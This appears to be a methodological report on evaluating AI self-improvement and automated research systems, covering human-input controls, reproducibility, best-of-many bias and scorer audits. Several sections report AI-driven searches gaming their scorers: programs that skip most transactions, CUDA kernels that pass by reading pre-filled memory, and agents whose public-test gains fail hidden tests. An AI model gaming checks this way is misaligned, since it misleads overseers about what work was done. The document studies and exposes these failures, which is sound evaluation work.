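Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that setting the direction was the only meaningful role people played. The ledger supports this for the day-to-day work, since the agents designed every experiment, but not for the project as a whole. People also built the environment, and they designed it using lessons from many earlier development runs. One lesson was that a fixed workflow made the agents perform worse.

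The researchers also measured how much one human input, the starting directions, helped the agents. These were brief suggestions, such as using interpretability tools or giving some training examples more weight. Without them, the agents quickly converged on similar ideas and recovered almost three times the human score, or somewhat less than 0.69. That is at least 0.28 below the 0.97 they reached with the directions, a loss of more than a third of their lead over the human baseline. The agents still beat the baseline without the directions. However, the test compared only one team of nine agents with another, and agents that share their findings are not independent.

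The human result of 0.23 is a weak reference point for what people can do. The researchers tuned existing methods, while the agents could invent new ones and had the researchers' code to build on. If the two researchers worked eight-hour days, they spent about 112 hours, a seventh of the agents' total.

On small models, the best method also worked on two kinds of data that the agents had not used in the search, recovering 0.94 of the gap in mathematics and 0.47 in coding. The coding score was still about twice that of the best human-tuned method. When the team tried one of the agents' leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, the score rose by only half a point, which was within the noise.

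A follow-up in August tested more thoroughly whether human direction helped. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 train small models to stop deceiving users, flattering them and misbehaving in other ways. They collected 30 ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers, started one run from each idea, and compared these with 30 runs in which the agents chose their own direction. The two sets of runs did about equally well.

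This is good evidence that the agents did not need an expert to tell them where to start. It doesn't show that they could do without human ideas, as Chen and colleagues point out, because both groups began with a review of the published literature. According to Anthropic's summary, the agents mostly converged on methods from that literature. On flattery, 98% of their proposals used one published technique. When the researchers removed the literature review from a run on that problem, the agents closed 20.7% of the safety gap instead of 29.4%. Each figure comes from a single run, so chance may explain part of the difference.

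The agents' best methods also beat the best human ideas, after an average of 6.4 hours with five agents in parallel. But the human researchers had at most eight hours and could not test or revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 scored attempts. Chen and colleagues therefore don't call this a direct comparison.

### Controls for human input

All methods should get identical prompts, but one shared prompt may not be enough, because an expert prompt written for one system can harm another, as ShinkaEvolve's did. Running every method with both a minimal prompt and an expert one is safer. The difference between each method's two scores then measures the effect of the expert hints.

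The starting program needs similar treatment. An uninformative starting program returns a valid but poor answer, so it gives the search no ideas. AutoML-Zero's empty programs are the extreme case. Starting this way helps measure what the search can find, but it exaggerates the practical gain, as slow starting code does in a speedup test. A second run from the best available program shows whether the system can improve on what people already have.

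Researchers should log every human intervention during the run. Feng and colleagues' "human-AI interaction cards" are a good model. The card for one Aletheia paper lists three human prompts, each a request to solve the next family of cases, and links to the full prompts and outputs. The card for another shows that people worked out the details of the agent's outline and found simpler proofs, so the paper counts as a collaboration. By contrast, Feng and colleagues report that OpenAI acknowledged giving its model human guidance on a set of research problems but did not disclose what the guidance was, so nobody outside the company can account for it.

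A log of one successful run may not show that people selected it from other attempts. Feng and colleagues say that successes were rare and that several of their papers came from unexpected good results in a wider test. The log should therefore include the problems and runs that produced no useful results.

Counting human hours shows how much work people did, which a list of tasks does not. The count should include the hours spent building the scorer, which can be the largest item. ASI-Bench took more than 31,000 hours of human work, over 500 for each task. Many systems can use the same tasks, so assigning all of those hours to a single run would be unfair, but a laboratory that builds a new environment for each project should report the full figure. The $18,000 in Anthropic's April study covers computing and model calls, not the time of the staff who built the environment.

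The most informative and most expensive control is a group of people given the same time, compute, starting code and access to the scorer as the AI. At the $150 an hour that Chen and colleagues paid their researchers, 800 hours would cost $120,000. For $18,000, a laboratory could hire people for 120 hours, about as long as the two researchers in April probably worked. Comparing the AI with their result of 0.23 is therefore closer to a comparison at equal cost than at equal time, although they were not trying to invent new methods. A laboratory could spend less by giving several researchers two or three days to develop and test their own ideas, then comparing their best score with the agents' best score after the same number of working hours and scored attempts.

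## Repeating the whole search and letting others repeat it

All of these comparisons rest on searches that could have turned out differently. A search draws some of its candidates at random, training adds more randomness, and a language model may give different answers to the same prompt. One successful search shows that a result is possible, but it takes several searches to find out how often to expect it.

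### Exact and broad reproducibility

A random seed is the number that starts a program's random-number generator, so the same seed gives the same sequence of random choices. Li and Talwalkar call a result exactly reproducible if someone else can run the same code with the same seeds and get the same numbers. They call it broadly reproducible if new seeds and small changes to the set-up give a similar result. Exact reproduction confirms that the published procedure produced the published number, but it can't rule out luck, because running the search again with the same seeds repeats the same random choices.

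Li and Talwalkar checked twelve papers that introduced new architecture search methods at three leading conferences in 2018 and 2019. They looked for four items:

- the search code, which produces the architecture
- the evaluation code, which trains that architecture and measures it
- a record of any extra tuning of the final network
- the random seeds for both stages.

None of the twelve papers was exactly reproducible. Five came with no code and one with only the evaluation code. The other six came with both search and evaluation code, but without the random seeds. ENAS and DARTS, which were among those six, also didn't document how the final network was tuned.

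Seeds alone would not have been enough to reproduce DARTS, because its image code gave different results even with a fixed seed. To get repeatable results, Li and Talwalkar had to switch off some of the graphics card's faster routines and load the data in a single thread. Their own random search with early stopping could not be repeated exactly either, because it ran on many machines at once and its choices depended on which network finished training first.

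A paper can fail this audit and still report a correct result. DARTS failed it, but Li and Talwalkar's independent run came within 0.02 percentage points of its published error on CIFAR-10.

### Retraining the winner is not repeating the search

Researchers often train the winning network several times and report the average. This takes little compute, but it only accounts for variation in training that one network and doesn't capture how much results vary between searches.

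Li and Talwalkar ran random search with weight sharing six times on CIFAR-10 and trained each of the six winning networks ten times. The winners' average errors were 2.85%, 2.86%, 2.88%, 2.95%, 2.98% and 3.00%. They compared the 2.85% network with DARTS. Its ten training runs had a standard deviation of 0.08 percentage points, which puts its true average between about 2.79% and 2.91%. Three of the other winners had averages outside that range. The average across all six searches was 2.92%, so the comparison understated DARTS's lead over the method.

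Part of the variation comes from short training runs, which rank networks badly. In the DARTS rerun, four searches produced four networks. The one that looked best after 100 epochs was the worst after 600, with an error of 3.05%, and the one that was best after 600, at 2.77%, had been third. Liu and colleagues had originally chosen among their four networks after 100 epochs.

### Why the best of several runs looks too good

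Suppose ten versions of a coding agent each have a 50% chance of solving any task. On a test of 60 tasks, luck alone gives their scores a standard deviation of about 6.5 percentage points. The best of the ten will score about 60% on average. On 60 new tasks, that same version will average 50%.

If the versions really differ, part of the winner's lead is real. Let $\mu$ be their average ability, $s$ the standard deviation of their true abilities and $e$ that of the noise in the test. When both are bell-shaped, the expected ability of a version that scored $x$ is

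$$\mu+\frac{s^2}{s^2+e^2}\,(x-\mu).$$

With $\mu=50$ and $s=e$, a winner that scored 64% has an expected ability of 57%, so on average half of its 14-point lead over $\mu$ is luck. The remedy is to retest the winner on tasks that weren't used to choose it.

Some scores contain no noise. For example, anyone can score a circle packing by adding up the radii, so the best packing from forty runs is as good as its score indicates. But someone who runs the method once should not expect to match it. Lindauer and Hutter sometimes needed several runs of the same code to reach a published result, and suspected that the original researchers had been lucky.

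### Forty runs of each method

Papers on evolutionary search with language models usually rank methods after one run each, or at most three. Oved, Pony and colleagues tested whether such rankings are reliable in *Evolution or Illusion?* (2026). They used the same three methods, five tasks and model as in their equal-token comparison, again with 40 runs of 200 rounds for each method on each task.

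They could calculate the result of any smaller experiment from the logs. A log lists every candidate's score in order, so it shows the best score that a run had reached after any number of rounds. To find the expected best of $k$ runs, they average over all possible groups of $k$. If three runs stand at 5, 7 and 9 after 50 rounds, the three possible pairs have best scores of 7, 9 and 9, and the expected best of two runs is 8.3. For 40 runs sorted from worst to best as $x_1,\dots,x_{40}$, the formula is

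$$\sum_{j=k}^{40} x_j\,\binom{j-1}{k-1}\Big/\binom{40}{k},$$

where the ratio is the share of groups in which $x_j$ is the best. This is the expected-best-score curve again, in its unbiased version, with whole searches in place of single trials.

The table lists the methods from best to worst after the full 200 rounds (higher scores are better):

| Task | Average of one run | Best of forty runs |
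|---|---|---|
| Cloudcast (thousandths) | AdaEvolve 1.50, OpenEvolve 1.33, EvoX 1.19 | EvoX 1.82, AdaEvolve 1.59, OpenEvolve 1.52 |
| Heilbronn (hundredths) | AdaEvolve 3.039, EvoX 2.955, OpenEvolve 2.931 | EvoX 3.523, AdaEvolve 3.498, OpenEvolve 3.388 |
| Circle packing | EvoX 2.6141, AdaEvolve 2.6137, OpenEvolve 2.5472 | EvoX 2.6360, AdaEvolve 2.6358, OpenEvolve 2.6234 |
| PRISM | AdaEvolve 26.285, EvoX 26.254, OpenEvolve 26.240 | AdaEvolve 26.788, EvoX and OpenEvolve 26.256 |
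| Transaction scheduling | AdaEvolve 4,766, EvoX 4,255, OpenEvolve 4,229 | AdaEvolve 21,277, OpenEvolve 4,973, EvoX 4,386 |

The winner changes on two of the five tasks. On Cloudcast, EvoX goes from last to first because its typical run does poorly but an occasional one does very well. AdaEvolve is therefore the better choice there for someone who can run the search only once, while EvoX is better for someone who can run it forty times.

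AdaEvolve's score of 21,277 on transaction scheduling comes from a flaw in the scorer, which accepts schedules that leave out most of the transactions. AdaEvolve exploited the flaw this heavily in two of its forty runs. If both scored about 21,000, the other 38 averaged about 3,900, below both rivals. In that case, AdaEvolve's lead in the one-run column also comes from those two runs. Publishing every run's score, or at least the median, would reveal this.

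The forty-run column is less reliable than it looks, because each figure is the maximum of a single group of forty runs, and another forty might rank the methods differently. Oved and colleagues also estimate how often a smaller budget gives the wrong ranking, but they treat the forty-run ranking as correct, so their estimate can't detect errors in it. Figures for the best of five or ten runs are more reliable because the logs contain many such groups. The one-run column is more reliable still, since it averages forty runs, and it is far more precise than a result from a paper that ran each method only once.

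The best way to divide a budget also differed between methods. Given a budget of 800 proposals on PRISM, EvoX did best with four runs of 196 rounds, and OpenEvolve with 36 runs of 22 rounds. Fixing the same number of rounds for every method can therefore favour one of them, although this made little difference on PRISM, where the scores were very close.

The early part of a search's log shows what a shorter search would have done only if the method doesn't plan around the search's total length. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tell their self-modifying agent how many rounds remain, so it might behave differently in a 50-round search than in the first 50 rounds of a 100-round search.

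### The Lindauer and Hutter checklist

Lindauer and Hutter turned the lessons of architecture search into 14 practices. Most carry over to language-model systems with small additions:

| Practice | When a language model makes the changes |
|---|---|
| 1. Release the training code | Release the scorer too |
| 2. Release the search code | Add the harness and all prompts |
| 3. Release it at once, without waiting to tidy it | Unchanged |
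| 4. Compare on the same benchmark, meaning the same dataset, search space and training code | Add the starting program and the model version |
| 5. Run ablations | Unchanged |
| 6. Use the same evaluation procedure for every method | Unchanged |
| 7. Report performance at each level of compute | Count tokens as well |
| 8. Compare with random sampling and random search | Use independent sampling if the improver edits code |
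| 9. Repeat with different seeds and publish them | Repeat the runs, but don't rely on seeds to fix the model's replies |
| 10. Use tables of precomputed results where possible | Replay logged runs, since no table can cover every program |
| 11. Control for hardware and software versions | Run rival methods in the same period on the same model version |
| 12. Report any tuning of the method's own settings | Include changes to the prompts |
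| 13. Report the compute for the whole process | Include the model calls |
| 14. Report every detail of the set-up | Add the provider, the exact model version and the dates |

The third practice matters because, as Lindauer and Hutter found, researchers who promise to release their code once they have time to clean it up often never do.

The use of random seeds needs the most rethinking, because a company that hosts a model controls part of the randomness. *The Price of an Explanation* (2026) reports eight runs of one evolutionary search on 120 tasks, all with the same random seed and stored initial samples. Scores still differed between runs on 23 tasks because the hosted model's replies varied. Under strict scoring, the number of tasks solved ranged from 58 to 64.

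Reusing the stored samples also hid a larger source of variation. In a smaller version of the search, the standard deviation was 0.19 tasks across four repetitions from one stored set, but 2.24 tasks when the researchers drew new initial samples each time. Researchers who repeat a search therefore have to rerun every step, including those whose output they normally keep on disk.

A provider can also update or withdraw a model, and then nobody can repeat the search exactly, however much the team released. Outsiders can still run the same harness with a current model and see whether it produces a similar gain, but if it doesn't, they won't know whether the original result was lucky or the new model responds differently. A team can prevent this by repeating the search at least once with an open-weight model, whose files anyone can keep.

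### How recent self-improvement papers compare

The agent in *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) rewrote its own code over 80 rounds and raised its score on SWE-bench, a test made from real software problems, from 20% to 50%. A run took about two weeks. The paper reports repeated runs only for Polyglot, a cheaper coding test, where three runs averaged 40.7% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points. The headline Polyglot score of 38.0% is below that average, so it was not a lucky pick. Two stripped-down versions scored 28.0% and 14.0%, differences far larger than the variation between runs. The paper reports no repeated runs for the SWE-bench comparison, in which the full system scored 50% and the better of the same two versions scored 39%. According to the paper, the code and full logs will be released.

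*Hyperagents* extends this system and comes closer to the checklist. Zhang and colleagues ran every method five times, reported medians with 95% confidence intervals and released all their logs. One task was to predict whether a conference had accepted a paper. A version that kept no archive of earlier agents had a median score of 0, but the interval reached 0.56, so at least one run did far better. If that had been the only run, the version would have looked like a success. The full system's median was 0.71, compared with 0.59 for a Darwin Gödel Machine that people had adapted to the task. Zhang and colleagues state that this difference is not statistically significant.

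In *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents*, Ren, Rong and colleagues (2026) ran their system, ELITE, from start to finish three times and did the same for two rivals, the Darwin Gödel Machine and the Huxley-Gödel Machine. ELITE rewrites its own harness without testing the candidate versions on tasks, while the rivals used 60 tasks from SWE-bench Pro to guide their searches.

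| System | SWE-bench Pro | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|---|
| ELITE | 86.7, 85.0, 85.0 | 72, 74, 74 | 68, 68, 72 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 86.7, 85.0, 88.3 | 64, 64, 62 | 62, 62, 64 |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | 86.7, 88.3, 90.0 | 68, 62, 66 | 64, 64, 66 |

On the two tests that no system had used in its search, ELITE's worst run beat every run of both rivals. On SWE-bench Pro the runs overlap, so the order there is uncertain. Most of the ablations ran only once. One of them, which tests the candidates and keeps the best instead of combining them, averaged 74.6% over the three tests, against 76.1% for ELITE. ELITE's average had a standard deviation of 0.8 points across runs, so a single run can't settle which is better. Removing the checks that reject broken code lowered the average to 52.0% over three runs, so the checks clearly help.

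Other gains have survived repetition. In *OpenJarvis* (2026), a language model adjusts the configuration of an AI system for personal devices. The gains of 13 to 32 points are many times the average standard deviation between runs (1.4 points), and keeping the best of five runs added only 1.2 points. *M* (2026) ran its search for agent memory designs five times on each of three benchmarks, and 14 of the 15 runs beat the strongest fixed alternative.

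### What to release and how many runs to ask for

A team should publish the items in the checklist and a log of every run it started. The log should include each candidate, its score, its parent and the model's full replies. An outsider can then run the search program with the recorded replies in place of the live model and check that it makes the same choices. This allows a form of exact reproduction even after the provider has withdrawn the model.

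The number of runs to ask for depends on the claim. The middle column below gives the lowest true success rate still plausible at 95% confidence when all $n$ runs succeed, $0.05^{1/n}$. The last column assumes $n$ runs of each of two equally good methods, and gives the chance that every run of the new one beats every run of the old one, $1/\binom{2n}{n}$.

| Runs of each method | Lowest plausible success rate | Chance of a clean sweep by luck |
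|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 1 in 2 |
| 3 | 37% | 1 in 20 |
| 5 | 55% | 1 in 252 |
| 10 | 74% | 1 in 184,756 |

Three runs of each method are a reasonable minimum when the difference is large, and five are much better. If the methods' results overlap, the team needs more runs. The team should fix the number in advance, because stopping after a good run is another way of picking the best result.

Pairing runs makes a small number of them more informative. *Fantastic Adaptive Taxonomies and How to Use Them* (2026) compares two kinds of feedback to a language model during a search, one of them new, with the same starting point and budget in each pair. On a set of theorem questions, the new feedback averaged 65.0% and the other 60.0%, with standard deviations of 4.3 and 6.1, so the two sets of scores probably overlap. But the new feedback won all four pairs, by 3.3, 3.3, 10.0 and 3.3 points. On a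 reading test, it won four pairs and tied one. If the two kinds of feedback were equally good, the new one would win all eight untied pairs once in 256 times.

Some searches are too expensive to run twice, but the team can still test what the search produced repeatedly, on new tasks and with other models. The agent that the Darwin Gödel Machine found on SWE-bench solved 59.5% of 200 tasks when it ran on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, while the starting agent solved 19.0%. With o3-mini, the figures were 33.0% and 23.0%. This is good evidence that the agent is better than the starting agent, even though the search ran only once. The agent from the Polyglot search improved from 14.2% to 30.7% with o3-mini, the model used to score candidates in that search, but only from 35.6% to 36.8% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

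The team can repeat a smaller version of the search, with fewer rounds or a cheaper model, and publish the spread of results. This helps estimate how often the search would find something as good as the product and whether it beats another search method, which testing the product alone can't show. For architecture search, Lindauer and Hutter similarly recommend many repetitions on precomputed tables and a few full-scale experiments. The small searches may vary more or less than the large one, so their spread is only a rough guide, but it is better than assuming the large search would give the same result again.

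## Checking the scorer and testing on unseen tasks

A search can reach the same high score on every run and still produce nothing useful, because every run uses the same tasks and the same scorer. The search may fit those tasks too closely (overfitting), in which case the gain disappears on new tasks. Or it may exploit a fault in the scorer that gives points for work that wasn't done.

These problems need separate checks. Testing on new tasks exposes overfitting, but a trick that exploits a flaw in the scorer will usually work on those tasks too. A better scorer exposes the trick, but using it only on the old tasks doesn't show whether the result holds on others.

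### Years of reuse in architecture search

A whole field can overfit to a benchmark even if every team handles the test data correctly. Researchers build on whichever methods scored well, so the test set gradually becomes a validation set. If a network's true error is 3%, its measured error on CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images has a standard deviation of 0.17 percentage points from the choice of images alone. If a hundred such networks made independent mistakes, the lowest measured error would be about 2.6%, even though all the networks were equally good. Real networks tend to misclassify the same images, which makes the effect smaller, but NASNet's record margin was only 0.16 points.

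In *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, Narang, Chung and colleagues (2021) tested whether published improvements to the Transformer work outside their original set-up. They re-implemented more than 40 changes in one codebase, trained each version on the same web text, and tested it on language understanding, summarization and question answering. They also trained each version separately on translation. Most of the changes did not meaningfully improve performance.

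The table compares the standard Transformer with two of the variants. SwiGLU is a small change to the formula inside each layer. The Evolved Transformer came from architecture search. Higher numbers are better, except for loss.

| Measure | Standard | SwiGLU | Evolved Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final training loss on unseen text | 1.838 | 1.789 | 1.863 |
| Language understanding | 71.66 | 76.00 | 73.67 |
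| Summarization | 17.78 | 18.20 | 10.76 |
| Question answering | 23.02 | 24.34 | 24.07 |
| Translation | 26.62 | 27.02 | 26.58 |
| Training steps per second | 3.50 | 3.53 | 3.09 |

SwiGLU helped on every task without slowing the model. The Evolved Transformer matched the baseline on translation but did far worse on summarization. It needed about a tenth less computation per step, but each step took longer to run. Google had measured a 25% energy saving for translation, which may therefore depend on the implementation.

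Most of the other changes that helped were also minor, made the model larger or slower, or had originally been developed in the same codebase that Narang and colleagues used. The shared codebase suggests that implementation details matter a great deal.

Narang and colleagues kept nearly all settings fixed, which may have favoured the standard Transformer. To check, they tried 25 configurations of one variant, the Universal Transformer. Its loss fell from 2.40 to 2.265, still worse than the standard model's 2.182. This test doesn't show whether tuning would help the other variants more. Faulty re-implementation is a less likely explanation, because the creators of six of the changes reviewed the code and confirmed it was correct.

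### Transfer to larger models

Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, repeated the exercise with 19 newer changes (the paper's count of 20 includes the baseline). They trained models with 1.2 billion weights and averaged their accuracy over 12 tests. Three runs of the baseline had a standard deviation of 0.21 percentage points. Six changes scored more than two standard deviations above the baseline, six scored more than two below it, and seven were in between. Only two of the improvements remained significant after a correction for testing 19 changes at once. One of them, HybridNorm, failed to train at 3 billion weights in all three attempts.

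The paper's results at 3 billion weights are encouraging, despite its title. Seven promising changes finished training at that size, and all beat the baseline, by 0.9 to 1.7 points. Zhao and colleagues trained the larger baseline only once, so an unlucky baseline run would have made all seven look good. But even the smallest gain is more than four times the standard deviation they measured at the smaller size. One of the seven was an activation function from Primer, another product of architecture search.

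The correction at 1.2 billion weights had therefore probably rejected several real improvements. The order of the seven also changed, and the best at 3 billion weights had ranked only seventh at 1.2 billion. A small-scale test can help researchers decide which changes to keep, but it may not show which will help most.

The choice of score matters too. Replacing a standard step in the model's attention mechanism with a sigmoid function raised the loss on unseen text by only 2.4% but lowered average test accuracy by 16 points. If an agent made this change together with one that cut the loss by 3%, a scorer based on loss alone would accept both.

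### Three transactions out of 300

New tasks would not have exposed the scorer fault that Oved and colleagues found, because the trick works on any workload. In their transaction-scheduling task, a program must put three workloads of 100 database transactions each in an order that finishes as early as possible. The score is

$$\frac{10^6}{1+\text{makespan}},$$

where the makespan is the total time the schedule takes. The scorer checked that a schedule was a valid ordering of the transactions it contained, but not that it contained all of them.

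AdaEvolve's best program scheduled one transaction from each workload and skipped the other 297, for a makespan of 46 and a score of 21,277. EvoX's best program scheduled every transaction, with a makespan of 227 and a score of 4,386. OpenEvolve's best program dropped about 45 transactions from one workload and completed the other two. Its score of 4,973 was higher than EvoX's, but not high enough to look suspicious.

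In their later study of token costs, Oved and colleagues re-ran the programs from both evolution and independent sampling and accepted only those that placed all 300 transactions. AdaEvolve's score fell from 5.06 times that of independent sampling to 1.02 times. Matching the two methods' tokens had left the ratio at 5.06. OpenEvolve's ratio fell from 1.14 to 1.02, and EvoX's stayed at 1.04. The audit left out three runs whose leading programs were all exploits, which slightly favours evolution because someone who had paid for those runs would have got little of use from them.

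They audited the other tasks too:

| Task | What the scorer accepted | Winning programs affected | Largest effect on evolution's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transaction scheduling | 3 of 300 transactions placed | 3 of 120 | 5.06 to 1.02 |
| Cloudcast | A false price for the data transfer | 2 of 113 | 1.08 to 1.05 |
| Cloudcast | No data sent | 2 of 113 | Under 0.1% |
| PRISM | 2% of requests answered | 22 of 120 | None, because a check had already excluded them |
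| Circle packing and Heilbronn | Nothing invalid | 0 of 120 on each | None |

Re-running a program does not always reveal a false score. On Cloudcast, the scorer calculated the price from data that the program supplied, so a second run gave the same false price. Oved and colleagues found the error by comparing that data with the real network. The audit also strengthened one positive result, because evolution's advantage of 23 to 28% on the Heilbronn problem came from programs whose output the scorer had checked properly.

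### Why longer searches find more faults

Suppose each proposal has one chance in a thousand of exploiting a fault. A search with 200 proposals then has an 18% chance of finding it, and one with 8,000 is almost certain to. A single discovery can be enough, because the search keeps the highest-scoring program and builds on it. In the worst transaction-scheduling run, the top 69 distinct programs all used the same exploit. Real improvements usually get harder to find as a search goes on, so the next big jump in the score becomes more likely to come from a fault.

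Small studies can easily miss such faults. Only two of AdaEvolve's forty runs found the extreme exploit, so the chance of it appearing in a study with three runs would have been about one in seven.

In *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents*, agents optimized code against public tests while the researchers kept a second set of tasks hidden. The share of optimizations that improved the public score without improving the hidden one rose from 26.4% after 10 steps to 57.8% after 100. These figures include both overfitting and scorer faults, which the hidden tasks alone can't separate. Asking the agent to criticize its own work cut the rate by 17 to 19 percentage points in some tests on graphics-card code, but it didn't consistently help on algorithm problems and sometimes made the results worse.

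An audit has to apply the same rule to both methods. In an invented example, a new method's best program scores 5,000 and its best valid program scores 4,300, while the figures for an older method are 4,900 and 4,200. If only the new method is audited, it loses by 600. If only the old method is audited, the new one wins by 800. When both are audited, the new method wins by 100.

### Sakana AI's corrected speedups

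In February 2025, the Japanese startup Sakana AI announced a system that writes CUDA kernels, small programs that each carry out an operation on an Nvidia graphics card. The team tried it on 250 operations from the machine-learning library PyTorch. Language models translated more than 91% of them into working kernels, and an evolutionary search then made the kernels faster. *The AI CUDA Engineer* (Lange, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) reported that 186 of the kernels were at least as fast as PyTorch's versions. The median speedup among those was 1.52, and a few kernels were more than 50 times as fast. The company advertised speedups of 10 to 100 times for common operations.

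An outside user who tested the kernels found that some had avoided the correctness check by exploiting how the scorer used memory. *KernelBench v0.1*, an update by Stanford's Scaling Intelligence Lab to the benchmark Sakana AI had used, describes a common trick of this type. The kernel does nothing, and passes because the scorer reads its output from memory that already holds the right answer.

Sakana AI had looked for such problems before the release. It had discarded some early results that reused PyTorch's answers and checked its top kernels on a range of inputs. According to Halfacree's *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025), the company apologized within days. It said the system could exploit other flaws in the benchmark's tasks, and that the company had tightened its scorer and would revise the paper.

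The follow-up, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* by Lange, Sun and colleagues (2025), shows how much the flaws mattered. A newer version of the system averaged a speedup of 3.13 on 200 of the tasks, but only 1.49 after the team excluded the flawed ones. Some gains on the excluded tasks may have been real, so 1.49 isn't a corrected average for all 200. Some kernels reached false speedups of 50 to 120 times.

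The team then built a stricter benchmark that checks each kernel with several inputs and starting conditions. The system still achieved speedups of up to 2.5 times on this benchmark. Kernels for two simple operations were less effective on input sizes that the search had not used, which indicates overfitting. Kernels for a larger part of an image-recognition network kept their advantage.

Lange and colleagues also used language models to look for incorrect kernels. The models classified 73 to 82% of kernels correctly, depending on the type of error. That made them useful for discarding bad proposals early, but the team still had to run the remaining kernels to confirm that they worked.

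### Transfer, saturation and regression in EliteTable

*EliteTable* (Farmer, 2026) shows how to read a held-out test when the results differ between tasks. A language model writes Python programs that control simulated machines, such as a lunar lander. Each search runs for ten generations of 50 programs, and the model draws on the ten best so far when it proposes new ones. A program's search score is its average over ten fixed episodes with different random conditions. After each search, Farmer tested the best program from every generation on 100 new episodes.

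Farmer ran ten searches on each of six tasks. The scores below are medians for the best programs from the first and last generations. Higher scores are better, including when they are negative.

| Task | Search score | Held-out score | Searches with a held-out gain | Final programs that reached the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 500 → 500 | 500 → 500 | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| MountainCar | −120.3 → −114.9 | −119.2 → −107.1 | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
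| Acrobot | −82.0 → −74.6 | −94.8 → −101.5 | 4 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| LunarLander | −32.8 → 258.0 | −39.0 → 214.0 | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| BipedalWalker | −39.6 → −7.6 | −39.3 → −7.7 | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| CarRacing | 226.1 → 775.3 | 206.7 → 691.8 | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

On four tasks, every search produced a gain that transferred to new episodes. If gains and losses were equally likely, ten results in the same direction would occur about one time in 500. A program can improve on new episodes and still be poor, as on BipedalWalker, where the final programs were better than the first ones but still far below the target of 300.

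In CartPole, the first generation already contained a program with the highest possible score, so later generations could not improve on it. The zero in the table means that the task was too easy to measure progress, not that the search failed.

In six of ten searches on Acrobot, the search score rose while the held-out score fell. The higher search score is therefore no evidence that the programs improved, though a six-to-four split could easily be chance and doesn't prove that they got worse. The median search score was about 13 points above the held-out score in the first generation and about 27 points above it in the last. Overfitting to the ten search episodes would widen the gap in this way.

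The new episodes used the same six tasks, so they don't test how the programs would handle a different machine. Farmer also had no independent-sampling baseline, and it notes that the language model and the search procedure never changed. The results support the claim that the programs improved, but not that EliteTable became better at improving them.

A held-out test can also reveal a benefit that the search never measured. In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026), a search repeatedly rewrote an agent's harness and kept versions with better grades. The researchers then tested the agents on 38 held-out combinations of kernel and training context, a type of work absent from the selection benchmark. Later agents cheated the scorer less often than earlier ones, although the test could not show which rewrites were responsible.

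### Carrying out the check

1. Set aside the held-out test before the search starts, and keep it out of reach. The agent should have no access to the tasks, answers or scoring code, and the designers should not use the results to adjust the system.
2. Score the final candidate once, along with the starting system. If the team changes the candidate after seeing the result, it needs new tasks for the next test.
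3. Inspect the winning program for skipped work and for assumptions about the inputs. Physical limits help here. A graphics card that reads 3 trillion bytes a second needs at least a millisecond to read 3 billion bytes from its main memory, so a kernel that seems to do so in a tenth of that time has probably skipped something.
4. Re-run the program under an independent scorer. Someone who has not seen the original scorer should write it from the task description, and it should start with cleared memory and get its facts from the task, not from the program. The best program from the baseline needs the same treatment.
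5. Test at another scale, with a larger model or different hardware. The weak-to-strong method that gained only half a point on a production model would have looked excellent without this step.

Improvement should be measured as the difference between the old and new systems' scores on the same held-out tasks. A new system can score lower on those tasks than it did during the search and still be better than the old one. The LunarLander programs scored lower on new episodes than during the search, but they were still much better than what the search started with.

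A small held-out test can miss a real gain. If two systems each solve about half of 100 tasks, the difference between their scores has a standard error of about 7 percentage points, so a true gain of 5 points could go unnoticed. With 800 tasks, the standard error is 2.5 points. Comparing the systems task by task usually reduces the standard error further, because both tend to fail on the same hard tasks.

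### What the checks cost

Testing the final program often takes little compute compared with the search. Each EliteTable search used about 5,000 episodes to score its candidates, so testing one final program on 100 new episodes adds 2% to that number. Oved and colleagues audited transaction scheduling with about six re-runs per search instead of 200, because they checked a program only if its score would beat the best valid score so far. They recommend making these re-runs unnecessary by recording, during the search, the facts an audit needs, such as how many transactions each program placed.

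Testing at a larger scale can take a lot of computing time. Zhao and colleagues needed about 16 hours on eight chips for each model with 1.2 billion weights, and about three days on 16 chips for each one with 3 billion, or about nine times as many chip-hours. A team with many candidates can reduce the computing time by testing only the most promising ones at the larger size, as long as it reports how it chose them. Writing a good independent scorer also takes skilled people's time, and this may be the largest part of the effort when the original scorer is complicated.

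### Results that anyone can check completely

Some results need no held-out test. If a proof checker such as Lean accepts a proof, the theorem holds for all the cases it covers, no matter how many attempts the search made or how strange the proof looks. A counterexample or a set of points also needs no such test if anyone can verify its properties.

Someone still has to check that the formal statement matches what people meant, because a flawless proof can prove the wrong statement. In Google DeepMind's test on Erdős problems, most of the technically correct answers did not answer the intended question.

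Many engineering results can be only partly checked in this way. A program can confirm that a schedule contains every transaction, and a formal proof can sometimes show that a kernel gives the right output for every permitted input. But the kernel's speed still has to be measured, and it may vary with the hardware and the size of the input.

A complete check also confirms only the result being checked. One correct proof shows that the system can solve that problem. Showing that the system has become better at mathematics requires comparing the old and new versions on problems that neither has seen, with the same budget for each.

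## Testing whether the improved system is better at improving

Comparing old and new versions of a system on unseen tasks shows whether the new one is better at those tasks. Recursive self-improvement also requires the new version to be better at producing the next improvement, and a system that is better at the tasks may not be. For example, Zhang and colleagues point out in *Hyperagents* that an agent that gets better at writing poetry does not necessarily get better at editing its own code.

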